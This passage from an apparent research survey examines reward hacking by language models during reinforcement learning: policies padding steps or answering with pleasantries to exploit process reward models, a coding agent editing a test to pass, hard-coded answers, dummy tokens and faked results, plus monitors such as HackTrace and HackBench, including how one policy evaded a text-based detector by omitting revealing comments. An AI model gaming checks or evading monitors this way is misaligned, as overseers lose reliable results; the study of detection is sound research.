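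The remaining formula led the policy to do the opposite and put its whole solution into one step. It gives each step a reward of $c_k/K$, where $c_k$ is +1 for a correct step and −1 for a wrong one, and $K$ is the number of steps. For step $k$, the training signal adds up the normalized rewards from there to the end:

$$A_k = \sum_{j=k}^{K} \frac{c_j/K - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the step rewards across all sampled solutions. This signal makes up 20% of the total, and the verdict makes up the rest.

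Dividing by $K$ gives ten correct steps 0.1 each and one correct step 1, so padding a solution with correct steps doesn't raise the total. But the formula also subtracts $\mu$ once per step, which favors solutions with fewer steps. If $\mu$ is 0.05, the first step of the ten-step solution gets $(1 - 10 \times 0.05)/\sigma = 0.5/\sigma$, while the one-step solution gets $0.95/\sigma$. The PRM made this worse because it usually judged only the opening part of the single large step and marked it correct.

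*ScalePRM* proposes a "step penalty" for both step-count exploits but gives no formula for it. On a smaller set of three benchmarks, Selective Advantage reached 44.0%, the verdict alone 41.1% and the divided reward 41.2%. Using the step scores directly therefore gained at most about three points over ignoring them, and it added two more ways to game the reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that every component added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

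Padding also appears outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for recall, the share of a human critic's points it covered. The model wrote far too many critiques, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark results. The researchers switched to an F1 score, which also penalizes points that don't match the human's. Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the judge to check for repetition before comparing critiques.

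### PURE replaces the sum with the minimum

*Stop Summation*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, attributes much of the trouble to how RL assigns credit. Ordinary RL values a step by adding its reward to all later rewards. With no discounting, the steps scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 get values of 2.0, 1.1 and 0.2. An early step's value includes every high score that follows, so it can keep growing as the solution gets longer.

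The researchers give an example of this from training, a nine-step solution. In the first three steps, the model only discusses how to approach the problem, and the PRM gave these steps high scores. In the other six, the model tries to solve the problem, and several of those steps are wrong. Summing gave the first three steps advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and the first wrong step −1.07. Training on these numbers makes the policy more likely to discuss the problem and less likely to attempt it. The PRM's scores were reasonable, so the credit rule caused the problem in this case.

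Their method, PURE, makes the worst step determine the value of the solution. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the return for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w.\end{cases}$$

All three steps in the small example now get 0.2, because the first two led to the third. Steps after the worst one get nothing, since they can't change the minimum. In the nine-step solution, every step gets a negative advantage, and the first wrong step gets the lowest.

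To avoid rewriting the training code, the researchers multiply each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores, then add up the results as usual:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i.$$

As $T$ approaches 0, the total approaches the minimum score. Training used $T = 0.1$, which gives a total of 0.201 for the three scores. Adding three padding steps that each score 0.9 raises the total only to 0.203.

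They trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 problems from the MATH dataset and compared PRM scores alone, correct answers alone, and PRM scores with correct answers for a tenth of the problems. The results below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Policy | Before training | PRM only | Answers only | PRM and a tenth of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
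| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

With the PRM, the policy matched the accuracy of training on answers alone in about 30% as many training steps. But summing the same PRM's scores made training collapse at step 25, whether or not the researchers included the correct answers. By step 80, the average had fallen to about 30%, below the untrained model's.

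The comparison between sum and minimum is strong evidence that the credit rule matters, but the benefit of adding a few correct answers is less certain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combined method beat answers alone by five points on average, but 4.5 of those points come from one competition benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The researchers also report the best version saved during each run, so the table shows how well a policy could perform before any collapse rather than how well it performed at the end of training.

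### The hacking that PURE did not stop

In every PURE run that relied on the PRM alone, the policy eventually hacked it. In the run shown in detail, this happened at step 270, when the PRM reward rose and the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had started answering with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing.

This is the empty-step loophole from the first table. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score can't depend on whether more steps follow. A pleasantry may be a harmless way to open a solution, but if the policy stops there, it becomes the whole solution. Because the solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, the solution then receives the pleasantry's good score.

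The researchers also saw policies put their whole solution into one step, and traced this to the *baseline*, the average that training subtracts from a reward. They had subtracted the other solutions' average reward per step from every step, so solutions with more steps lost more, much as in *ScalePRM*. They removed this bias by basing the average on tokens and a fixed maximum length.

One suggestion is that generative PRMs, which write out their reasoning, might recognize an empty answer. *ScalePRM* used generative PRMs, and they also needed format checks to prevent a collapse.

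Even checking answers did not prevent every failure. In one run, the researchers doubled the weight of the PRM's scores and kept the correct answers for a tenth of the problems. At step 361, long and repetitive solutions began to pass the answer check, and training collapsed four steps later. The researchers tried withholding the correct-answer reward from such solutions, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

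### Why one policy learned before it collapsed and another did not

Tiwari and colleagues also scored solutions by their lowest step, but their policy collapsed to one empty sentence within 100 training steps and never learned any mathematics. PRM-only training ended in collapse in both studies, though they differed in how long this took and whether the policy improved first.

The difficulty of the problems probably explains much of the difference. The larger mathematics model in *Stop Summation* solved 71.8% of its MATH test problems before training. Tiwari and colleagues gave a general-purpose 1.5-billion-parameter model AIME competition problems that it almost never solved.

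If an honest attempt has a lowest step score of 0.9 when it is right and 0.2 when it is wrong, a policy that is right with probability $p$ earns $0.2 + 0.7p$ on average under the minimum. An empty remark earns 0.9 every time, so it beats honest work for any $p$ below 1. But training can't reinforce an empty remark until the policy writes one. At $p = 0.7$, most batches contain both right and wrong solutions, so training can reinforce the right ones in the meantime. Near $p = 0$, almost every honest attempt scores 0.2, and an empty remark may be the only response that scores higher.

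The studies also assigned credit differently. PURE gives each step its own return and gives no credit to steps after the worst one. Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest score as a single reward for the whole solution and trained with GRPO, which divides each reward's difference from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. When the honest attempts all score about the same, one empty response that happens to score higher can produce a large training update in its favor.

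They also used different PRMs, and nobody has changed these factors one at a time. The experiments in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* all used PURE's rule and MATH problems, yet some policies collapsed far sooner than others, which is a reason not to rely on any one explanation.

### Paying for changes in a score

Another repair keeps the sum but pays for changes in a score instead of the score itself. Let $\Phi(s)$ be a score for the state of the work after a given step, such as a value PRM's estimate of the chance of success. *Potential-based reward shaping* adds this bonus when the policy moves from state $s$ to state $s'$:

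$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

With no discounting, the bonuses over a rollout of $T$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Every rollout for a prompt starts from the same $\Phi(s_0)$. If the developer also sets $\Phi$ to 0 once the policy has submitted its answer, all of them receive the same total bonus, $-\Phi(s_0)$. Adding the same amount to every rollout can't change which one has the highest reward.

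For example, suppose a solution's score starts at 0.5 and is 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 after its three steps. The step bonuses are +0.4, 0 and −0.7, and submission adds −0.2, for a total of −0.5. Three padding steps that leave the score at 0.9 would not change the total. A rollout that raises the score to 0.9 with an empty remark and then submits gains 0.4 and loses 0.9, which is also −0.5, so only the outcome reward can separate these rollouts.

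Setting the final score to 0 is essential. Otherwise, the total is the last score minus a constant, and the policy can still gain by ending on a high score.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved the general result in 1999. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), they also showed that bonuses of this form are the only ones that always leave the optimal policy unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* illustrates the problem they solved with the example of a navigation agent that earns a bonus at each landmark and learns to circle one landmark forever. If the bonus were the change in a score, the agent would lose as much by leaving the landmark as it had gained by arriving.

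*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that repeated bonuses can favor longer rollouts or delay the end of a task. A bonus given only once can't accumulate, but it can still change which rollout scores best.

A poor state score can still do harm, because the theorem covers which policy is best but not how quickly training will find it. *Scaling of Search and Learning* mentions a 2024 study in which shaping with another policy's value estimates made results worse. Newer methods also use the idea without keeping the guarantee. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) rewards steps that raise a score based on the model's confidence and correctness. To discourage needless checking, it also gives steps less credit for a right answer after that score has leveled off. This may save computation, but the cancellation above doesn't apply to it.

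### Making any step reward cancel

Most PRM scores are not changes in a potential. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapt two methods that convert ordinary step scores into a form that protects the outcome reward. The simpler one, a version of Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), subtracts the rollout's average score from each step:

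$$F'_t = F_t - \bar F.$$

The scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 become about +0.23, +0.23 and −0.47, which add up to 0. The padded solution's scores also add up to 0, and the single empty step scores 0. Good steps still score higher than bad ones within a solution, but the total no longer depends on the number of steps. The method also discards some useful information, since a solution with only excellent steps and one with only poor steps both get all zeros.

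The other method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), adjusts the PRM's total according to whether the answer is correct. Let $P$ be that total from some point in the solution onward, and let $P^\star$ be a reference level based on the best PRM total from the same point. A correct answer earns an outcome reward of 1. After the adjustment, the combined rewards are

$$\text{correct: } \max(P, P^\star) + 1, \qquad \text{wrong: } \min(P,\; P^\star + 1 - \epsilon),$$

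where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. A correct answer always gets at least $P^\star + 1$, and a wrong one always gets less.

The new versions assume no discounting and access to the finished rollout. ADOPS also assumes that each state follows with certainty from the last, as when a model adds a line to its own reasoning. ADOPS may fit coding runs less well, because an agent's commands can have unpredictable results.

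Forbes and colleagues tested the methods on the existing VersaPRM dataset, which has about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions. Each step is labeled +1 or −1, and each final answer is marked right or wrong. For every question, they found the solution with the highest combined reward and checked whether its final answer was right.

| Reward | Correct and top | Correct but not top | Wrong but top |
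|---|---|---|---|
| Original sum | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% |
| DELTA, an earlier correction | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% |
| GRM | 52.2% | 0% | 0% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of all solutions, and the rest are wrong answers that did not earn the highest reward. The 3.2%, or roughly 2,700 solutions, is better evidence of an incentive to hack than the 44.8%, because it consists of wrong answers that earned the highest reward. The 44.8% includes correct answers that lost only to another correct answer with more good steps.

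The zeros for GRM follow from the arithmetic, because if the step rewards always add up to 0, only the outcome reward is left and a correct answer must rank first. The test therefore confirms that the problem exists in real PRM data and that the formulas work as intended. Forbes and colleagues did not train a policy in this test, so it doesn't show whether the adjusted scores still help a policy learn.

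Agrawal and colleagues take a more cautious approach, using the step scores only when the outcome check gives no learning signal.

### When the outcome grader is the one being exploited

All of these guarantees protect the outcome reward from the PRM. They assume the outcome reward is right, which it isn't in the six-step coding run.

Suppose a PRM correctly penalizes the test edit with a score of −2 and gives every other step 0. An honest run that fails to fix the bug gets 0 from both the PRM and the test suite. If the developer adds the two rewards, the run with the test edit earns $1 - 2 = -1$, which is less than the honest run's 0, so training discourages the edit.

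GRM removes that protection by subtracting the average step score, −1/3, from every step. The edit then gets about −1.67 and each of the other five steps gets about +0.33. These add up to 0, so the run keeps its full outcome reward of 1. Editing the test once again earns more than failing honestly, even though the PRM identified the exploit. Potential-based shaping and ADOPS have the same effect, because they also prevent step scores from outweighing the outcome reward.

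A developer therefore has to decide which grader to trust more before choosing a repair. If a program can check the answer reliably, the outcome score should take priority over the step scores. If the agent can rewrite the check, a reliable objection to one step needs to be able to outweigh the outcome reward, as the overseer's disapproval does in MONA.

The adjusted scores can still help locate the exploit, since the edit remains by far the lowest-scoring step in the run. To compare runs, a reviewer would need the PRM's original scores, because GRM makes every run's total the same.

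## Whether a detector of wrong steps recognizes an exploit

A developer can penalize the test edit only if the PRM gives it a low score. PRMs learn either to find mistakes or to estimate the chance of success, and an exploit may be neither a mistake nor a cause of failure. In the six-step coding run, step 5 is a working edit that leads directly to a reward of 1.

### How a correctness PRM might score the edit

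In mathematics, cheating usually involves writing something false. A solver that replaces a number in the problem with an easier one makes an error that a correctness PRM can catch. Qwen's PRM caught such errors in Tiwari and colleagues' tests with altered numbers.

Developers often legitimately update tests when they change what a function is supposed to do, so replacing 12 with 10 looks like ordinary work. The edit is valid code, and step 6 shows that it had the intended effect. A PRM that learned only whether steps are valid could easily give it a high score. To give it a low score, the PRM would have to connect the edit to the user's request for 12 and treat the test as something the agent had no right to change.

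Training labels can make this harder. The agent's first repair, at step 3, doesn't work, so an annotator might mark it as the first error. Correctness labels usually stop at the first error. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, deleted every step after the first one labeled incorrect from their PRMs' training data. A PRM trained this way gets no examples of what an agent does after its first mistake, which may be when the agent turns to an exploit. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, noticed that OpenAI's o4-mini occasionally cheated on arithmetic puzzles when it could not find a correct solution.

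Some training methods would not examine step 5. VPPO, for example, uses a PRM to find the first error only in failed rollouts, and the grader counts this rollout as a success.

### How a value PRM would score it

A value PRM has the opposite problem, because it inherits the grader's flaw and may accurately predict how much the edit raises the grader's score. *AgentPRM* (2025), for example, scores an agent's action by the reward expected at the end of the task, regardless of how the agent earns it.

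Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, recommend rewarding the change in expected success:

$$A^\pi(s_t,a_t) = Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - Q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

Here $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$ is the chance that policy $\pi$ succeeds after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Suppose the coding agent has a 0.20 chance of passing the visible tests before step 5 and a 0.95 chance afterward. The edit at step 5 then gets a credit of +0.75, the largest in the rollout.

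Setlur and colleagues separate this reward from correctness. They argue that a policy may need to write trivial or even incorrect steps before it finds an answer, so a step should count as good if it makes success more likely. In RL, their method improved accuracy by more than 6% over outcome reward models and needed only a fifth to a sixth of the data. Their argument is good for mathematics problems with reliable answer checks, but in the coding run the same rule would strongly encourage the exploit.

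Setlur and colleagues also show that if the estimates come from the policy being trained, adding these step rewards gives the same training update as the outcome reward alone. The step scores divide the grader's verdict among the steps without adding evidence about whether it was right. They therefore take the estimates from a different model, which helps the policy explore, but they still measure that model's success with the same grader.

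*SCAN* (2025) also points out that a step's correctness and its value can differ even when the grader is sound. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by labeling about 860,000 examples both with sampled continuations and with a language-model judge. They also trained a PRM on 264,000 human-labeled examples from PRM800K.

On the hardest problems in ProcessBench, the PRM trained on continuation labels found the first error in 12.1% of flawed solutions. The PRM trained on the judge's labels found it in 22.3%, and the one trained on human labels in 29.8%. But the PRM trained on continuation labels was slightly better at picking one of eight solutions, with an average accuracy of 65.9%, compared with 65.3% and 64.9% for the other two. That lead may be too small to mean much, but the results show that a PRM can be useful for choosing answers and still be poor at finding bad steps.

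Zhang and colleagues kept only the examples where both kinds of automatic label placed the error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. Because correctness scores and value scores disagree this often in ordinary mathematics, a disagreement between them is weak evidence of an exploit.

### Using hidden tests to find the step

Comparing two value estimates is more promising. One estimate uses the visible tests, and the other uses hidden tests that the agent cannot read or change. Let $V_g$ be the chance of passing the visible tests and $V_h$ the chance of passing the hidden ones. The difference between their changes at step $t$ is

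$$D_t = \big[V_g(t)-V_g(t-1)\big] - \big[V_h(t)-V_h(t-1)\big].$$

With invented numbers, the coding run might look like this:

| After step | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Change in visible | Change in hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.02 | +0.75 | −0.18 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.02 | 0.07 |

The visible estimate rises at step 5 because the broken function will now pass the tests. The hidden estimate falls because an agent that sees its tests pass will probably submit without repairing the function. An honest repair might raise the two estimates to 0.95 and 0.90, a difference of only 0.05, so the value PRM's error can be used to locate the exploit.

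The differences add up to the final disagreement between the graders, minus any disagreement at the start:

$$\sum_t D_t = (R_g-R_h) - \big[V_g(0)-V_h(0)\big],$$

where $R_g$ and $R_h$ are the final visible and hidden results. In the example, the estimates start equal and the results are 1 and 0, so the differences add up to 1. This matches the definition of reward hacking that Khalifa and colleagues use for their puzzles, in which the visible reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. The calculation divides that disagreement among the steps.

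The hidden tests must be trustworthy, and a reviewer needs a saved copy of the environment after each step. With eight continuations per step, the estimates would also require 2,112 extra runs for Li and colleagues' median run of 264 commands.

Eight continuations may not be enough. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* warns against treating the observed share as the true probability, because repeating the sampling could produce a different count. If the true chance of success is 0.20, all eight continuations will fail about one time in six, and at least half will succeed about one time in 18. A reviewer can reduce the noise by running both sets of tests on the same continuations, since a continuation that passes both or fails both adds nothing to the gap between the estimates. If there is only one large jump, the reviewer could also use binary search and sample from about nine positions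 instead of 264.

The estimates also depend on which model generates the continuations. If the coding agent nearly always edits the test once it gets stuck, its visible estimate may already be high at step 4, so the jump would come earlier, perhaps at the onset. A policy that hacks almost every time might show a large gap from the start and no jump. A more capable and honest model could instead restore the test and repair the function. Both estimates would then be high after step 5, and the exploit would barely show. Setlur and colleagues describe a similar limitation in mathematics, where continuations from a model that can succeed from any step don't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

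A large difference between the visible and hidden estimates doesn't prove that the agent cheated. Suppose it repairs the function for the cases the visible tests cover but overlooks an unusual input. The visible estimate might rise to 0.95 and the hidden one only to 0.30, a difference of 0.65 caused by an honest mistake. Khalifa and colleagues warn against treating every solution that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones as a hack. In their coding experiments, they used a language model to look for copied test values and hard-coded answers. Its labels agreed moderately to substantially with human labels (Cohen's kappa between 0.60 and 0.81).

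The method can also miss a failed exploit, since an edit that doesn't raise the chance of reward may leave no gap to find.

### HackTrace separates attempts from successes

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a monitor trained on successful exploits would also recognize failed ones. The researchers collected 173,561 trajectories in which the language model Qwen3-8B tried to solve programming problems. The model had up to three turns, with test feedback between them. In one version of the environment, it could edit both its solution and the test file. In the other, the tests were read-only.

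Each trajectory has two labels. The behavior label is positive if the final files show a shortcut, such as altered tests or hard-coded answers. The success label is positive only if the shortcut also passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. A language-model judge examined 136,900 trajectories, and the researchers labeled the rest negative because those runs had failed without changing the tests. A human annotator later agreed with the final labels on 97% of a sample of 305.

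The monitor reads the coding model's *internal states*, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer as it generates text. The main version scores each token with a simple formula applied to the states from two layers, then averages the eight highest scores. A few suspicious tokens can therefore raise the score of a long response, and the language model doesn't have to run again. A fuller version also uses other summaries of the internal states, along with features of the finished code and tests. It distinguished shortcuts from honest attempts at the same problem with a mean AUC of 0.997 and added about 8 milliseconds of computation.

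The choice of label made a large difference. On problems with editable tests, monitors based on internal states had these AUCs:

| Training label | Finding successful exploits | Finding all shortcut attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.882–0.987 | 0.133–0.650 |
| Behavior | 0.721–0.819 | 0.962–0.998 |

An AUC of 0.133 means the monitor usually rated an honest run as more suspicious than a shortcut attempt on the same problem. Only 333 of the 2,478 shortcut attempts in this part of the test set succeeded. Training on the success label had taught the monitors to treat failed shortcuts, like honest work, as negative examples.

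The success-trained monitors had also seen very few successful test edits, which could have explained the result. To check this, Jiang and colleagues trained both kinds of monitor only on editable-test problems and gave each kind 294 positive examples. The AUCs for finding attempts were 0.94 and 0.99 with behavior labels, and 0.44 and 0.18 with success labels. The pattern also held for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

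Monitors trained on success labels did detect attempted shortcuts when tests were read-only and most shortcuts worked, with AUCs of 0.945 to 0.997. The scores for detecting successful exploits on problems with editable tests are less certain than they look, because 80% of those exploits came from three problems.

These monitors are not value PRMs, and their success label is narrower because it requires a shortcut as well as a reward. Still, the experiment shows why training labels based on success are a poor substitute for labels based on behavior. A failed exploit and an honest failure can get the same success label, even though a reviewer should treat them differently.

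### Training with the behavior monitor

Jiang and colleagues also used the monitor to penalize shortcuts during GRPO training. They gave each rollout the reward

$$R-\lambda\psi,$$

where $R$ is 1 for passing the visible tests and 0 otherwise, $\psi$ is the monitor's score from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The tests were read-only, so the policy could cheat by hard-coding answers or handling the visible examples as special cases, but it could not edit the tests as the agent does at step 5.

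Without the penalty, 82–91% of passing solutions cheated. With $\lambda$ set to 2 or 10, the share fell to 1–5%. Honest solutions that passed the visible tests also became more common, rising from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%, and those that also passed the hidden tests rose from 3–6% to 16–17%.

Smaller penalties worked less well. At $\lambda=0.5$, 81% of passing solutions still cheated after 120 training steps of the usual length. The monitor detected the cheating, giving cheating solutions an average score of 0.88, but they still received a reward of $1-0.5\times0.88=0.56$, while failed rollouts averaged about −0.08.

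Those runs included some problems with deliberately wrong visible tests, which no honest solution could pass. This may help explain why small penalties worked better in Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic environment, where they brought the hacking rate below 20%. A hack there still earned between 0.25 and 0.75, more than the 0 for failing, but the policy could earn the full reward of 1 by solving the puzzle.

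The type of evidence a monitor used also affected how well it held up in training. Jiang and colleagues tried a penalty based on the words in the finished files, and the policy learned to evade it, mostly by leaving out revealing comments. That detector's AUC on passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240. The HackTrace monitor, which the policy had not trained against in that run, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. When the penalty instead used a detector that checked for visible test answers in the code, along with other features, the policy did not evade it within 240 steps, so reading internal states was not the only approach that worked.

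A monitor can also do damage by penalizing honest work. One alternative to HackTrace ran the model again, asked whether it had responded truthfully, and read its internal states after a fixed answer of "Yes". In longer runs with $\lambda=10$, the share of attempts with an empty solution rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360. Under the HackTrace penalty, it fell from 26% to about 21%. Late in the first 120 steps, the alternative penalized honest passing solutions by an average of 1.99 reward units, twice the reward for passing. Training the alternative on the completed behavior labels prevented the collapse into empty solutions, and its results were then statistically similar to HackTrace's.

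HackTrace's labels don't record which action introduced a shortcut, because they cover whole trajectories and come from the final files. The penalty also applies to the whole rollout. The monitor can produce a score before the model finishes writing, and its AUC was 0.917 halfway through the final turn and 0.949 at three-quarters. But Jiang and colleagues say they did not measure how long before a shortcut begins the monitor gives a warning. The highest-scoring tokens might show a reviewer where to look, but nobody has checked them against labeled exploit steps.

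### Legitimacy as a separate label

A shortcut can be illegitimate even if the final solution is correct. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) studied this using nine programming problems with faulty tests. Some tests rejected valid solutions, and others contained incorrect data. An agent could therefore solve the problem correctly and still have an incentive to edit the tests.

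Gomez decided before the analysis that any edit to the test files during a run would count as reward hacking, even if the solution was correct. Khalifa and colleagues' definition would not count such an edit as hacking if the solution was correct, because the agent's true reward would be 1. Gomez's definition is more useful for labeling steps, since a reviewer can judge the edit without knowing whether the rest of the work was good.

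In one version of the experiment, agents could report the faulty test with a dedicated tool, and a written policy prohibited editing tests or hard-coding outputs. Across eight frontier models, the share of runs with reward hacking fell from 23.6% to 5.3%, with no detectable change in how many problems the agents solved. The policy alone reduced it to 9.7% and the reporting tool alone to 15.0%. Reporting the fault is a legitimate response to a test the agent isn't allowed to change, but a value PRM might give it a low score because it doesn't make the visible tests pass.

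A label for locating exploits should therefore ask whether a step is a legitimate way to earn the reward, given the task and the agent's permissions. The answer can differ from whether the step is correct or useful:

| Action | Valid step? | Raises the visible score? | Legitimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying a repair that doesn't fix the bug | No | No | Yes |
| Changing the test at step 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
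| Making the same edit when the grader has its own copy | Yes | No | No |
| Correcting a faulty test without permission | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reporting a faulty test | Yes | No | Yes |

Asking a model directly about shortcuts doesn't guarantee that it will detect them reliably. Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the problem and the finished files and asked whether the submission took a shortcut, with test edits as an example. The AUC was 0.995 when the tests were read-only but only 0.672 when the agent could edit them.

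People also need clear rules for these labels. In the HackTrace audit, the human annotator disagreed with the final labels on nine trajectories. Five of them involved test edits that the annotator did not consider shortcuts. Some of those edits changed the expected output, as the agent does at step 5.

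## How accurately exploits are located today, and from what evidence

The most direct test of locating exploits is HackBench, which Li and colleagues built from their 169 research-agent runs. A language model reads a whole run and identifies by number the commands that carried out the hack. The best of the eight models tested scores about 65 out of 100, and six score below 53.

Other studies report figures from 36% to 97%, but most of them measure how well a monitor detects that a run contains an exploit, not how well it locates the exploit. Some give the monitor evidence that a transcript doesn't contain.

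### Building HackBench

GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced the runs by working on 13 machine-learning research tasks using only a terminal. The tasks included training a language model with a fixed amount of computation, choosing data for fine-tuning, and making a model answer requests faster.

Li and colleagues first looked for hacks that agents committed on their own. Agents rarely hacked when the instructions prohibited it, and the hacks the researchers found were of only a few types, such as made-up results and cherry-picked random seeds. The researchers therefore listed eight categories of hacks and planted examples from them. Some categories, such as editing the grader or training on the test data, fit almost any task. Others depend on how the task measures success. In a speed test for a language-model server, an agent can return dummy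 tokens, which in one example raised the measured throughput from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second.

To plant a hack, the researchers had GLM-5.2 insert the offending commands into a real run and revise only the later terminal output that those commands would have changed. For example, in an honest but failed attempt at the six-step coding task, GLM-5.2 would add the test edit and change the next test result from a failure to a pass. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked whether the inserted commands were reward hacking and whether the later output was consistent with them. People decided the cases where the models disagreed. This produced 128 runs.

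The other 41 runs contain natural hacks. GPT-5.6 Sol screened each transcript in eight pieces, the setup that had found the largest share of hacks in a pilot study. People then audited the results.

Across the benchmark, 1,312 of the 60,468 commands are hacks. The median run has one hack, and the run with the most has 383.

### What the monitors found

Each monitor receives the task instructions and the transcript, with every command numbered. It is instructed to list all the commands that execute the hack and no others, excluding inspection, setup and honest training. The target is therefore the exploit step rather than the onset. For the coding run, the right answer would be step 5 alone.

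Li and colleagues score each run by precision, the share of flagged commands that are hacks, and recall, the share of hacks that the monitor flags. They combine the two into an F1 score, using the same harmonic mean as ProcessBench.

A monitor that flagged steps 4 and 5 of the coding run would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. One that flagged only step 6 would score 0, even though a reviewer who opened step 6 would probably notice the edit just before it. The results below are percentages averaged over all 169 runs.

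| Monitor | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.88 | 72.64 | 69.68 |
| Muse Wonder | 61.47 | 64.98 | 67.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.99 | 68.55 | 54.84 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.66 | 54.10 | 56.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.47 | 54.59 | 58.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.90 | 57.87 | 55.20 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.03 | 38.39 | 44.71 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.33 | 32.96 | 37.40 |

Even the lowest of these scores is far better than a monitor could get by flagging every command. In a run with one hack among 264 commands, flagging everything gives a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/264, so the F1 is about 0.8%. In the run with the highest share of offending commands, 31.5%, the F1 would be 48%. A few runs are therefore much easier to score well on than the median one.

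Li and colleagues calculate F1 separately for each run and then average it, so Claude Opus 5's F1 of 65% is not the share of hacks it finds. A run's F1 drops whenever either precision or recall is low. If a hack takes five commands and the monitor names only one of them, precision is 100%, recall is 20% and F1 is 33%, but a reviewer would still have a good place to start reading. Because of these drops, the average F1 is also lower than the 71% that the average precision and recall would give.

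Which model is most useful depends on whether a person or an automatic system acts on its answer. GPT-5.6 Sol has the second-highest recall but flags many commands that weren't part of an exploit. A person who checks each flagged command might accept that, since checking a few extra commands takes much less time than reading a million characters. An automatic system that acted on every flag would need better precision.

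Exploits are hard to locate partly because rollouts are long, but also because the monitor has to know what real progress on the research task would look like. Li and colleagues audited the graders and found exploits that involve no obviously suspicious command. In one task, the agent has to improve the training of a simulated hopping robot. A robot that stands still collects about 1,000 points per episode just for staying upright, and the agent could honestly report that score. In another task, a model has to predict the next frames of a video that is mostly black. A prediction close to the average frame can score better than a real attempt that is slightly out of place, and one agent saved a model called "ZeroPredictor".

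People can also need help identifying exploits. Li and colleagues describe an evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, in which agents tried to train a small language model to a target loss as quickly as possible. Some agents froze the model's weights or stopped training as soon as they hit the target. METR needed help from the speed competition's maintainer to distinguish these brittle gains from legitimate optimization.

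### Limits of the HackBench scores

Every run in HackBench contains a hack, so although the monitors may return an empty list, the benchmark can't measure how often they would flag an honest run. A developer who monitors ordinary runs, most of which may be honest, would need to know that rate before trusting a flag.

About three-quarters of the hacks are planted, and the published scores average planted and natural hacks together. Planted hacks could be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A planted command may stand out because it doesn't fit the agent's plan, but an agent that decides to cheat may write down why, which makes the hack easier to find.

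Some of the monitors also helped build the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol screened the natural runs, so any hack it missed never reached the human auditors, which probably inflates its measured recall on those runs. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 audited the planted hacks, which influenced the labels. GLM-5.2 wrote those hacks but still came last. Claude Opus 5 didn't help build the benchmark, so this overlap doesn't explain its lead.

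For five of the 13 tasks, the reward recorded at the end of the run was only a placeholder. In four of them, it depended on changes to the task's files, and separate scripts handled the research metrics. In the fifth, it was always 0. A hack in one of these runs may be a clear attempt to fake a research result, but the recorded reward can't show whether the attempt would have worked.

HackBench also provides little evidence about process reward models (PRMs), because its monitors are prompted general language models that can read the whole run before answering. In the coding run, a monitor can use the tests suddenly passing at step 6 to trace the edit that caused it, while a PRM, which sees only the steps so far, has to flag the edit as soon as it appears. The closest comparison for agents is AgentProcessBench, but its runs average fewer than nine steps and its errors are mostly ordinary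 mistakes.

Li and colleagues cite 2026 work by Martin and Roger and by Jotautaitė and colleagues, which found that existing benchmarks may overestimate monitors' performance because the benchmark runs are relatively short and the hacks lack variety.

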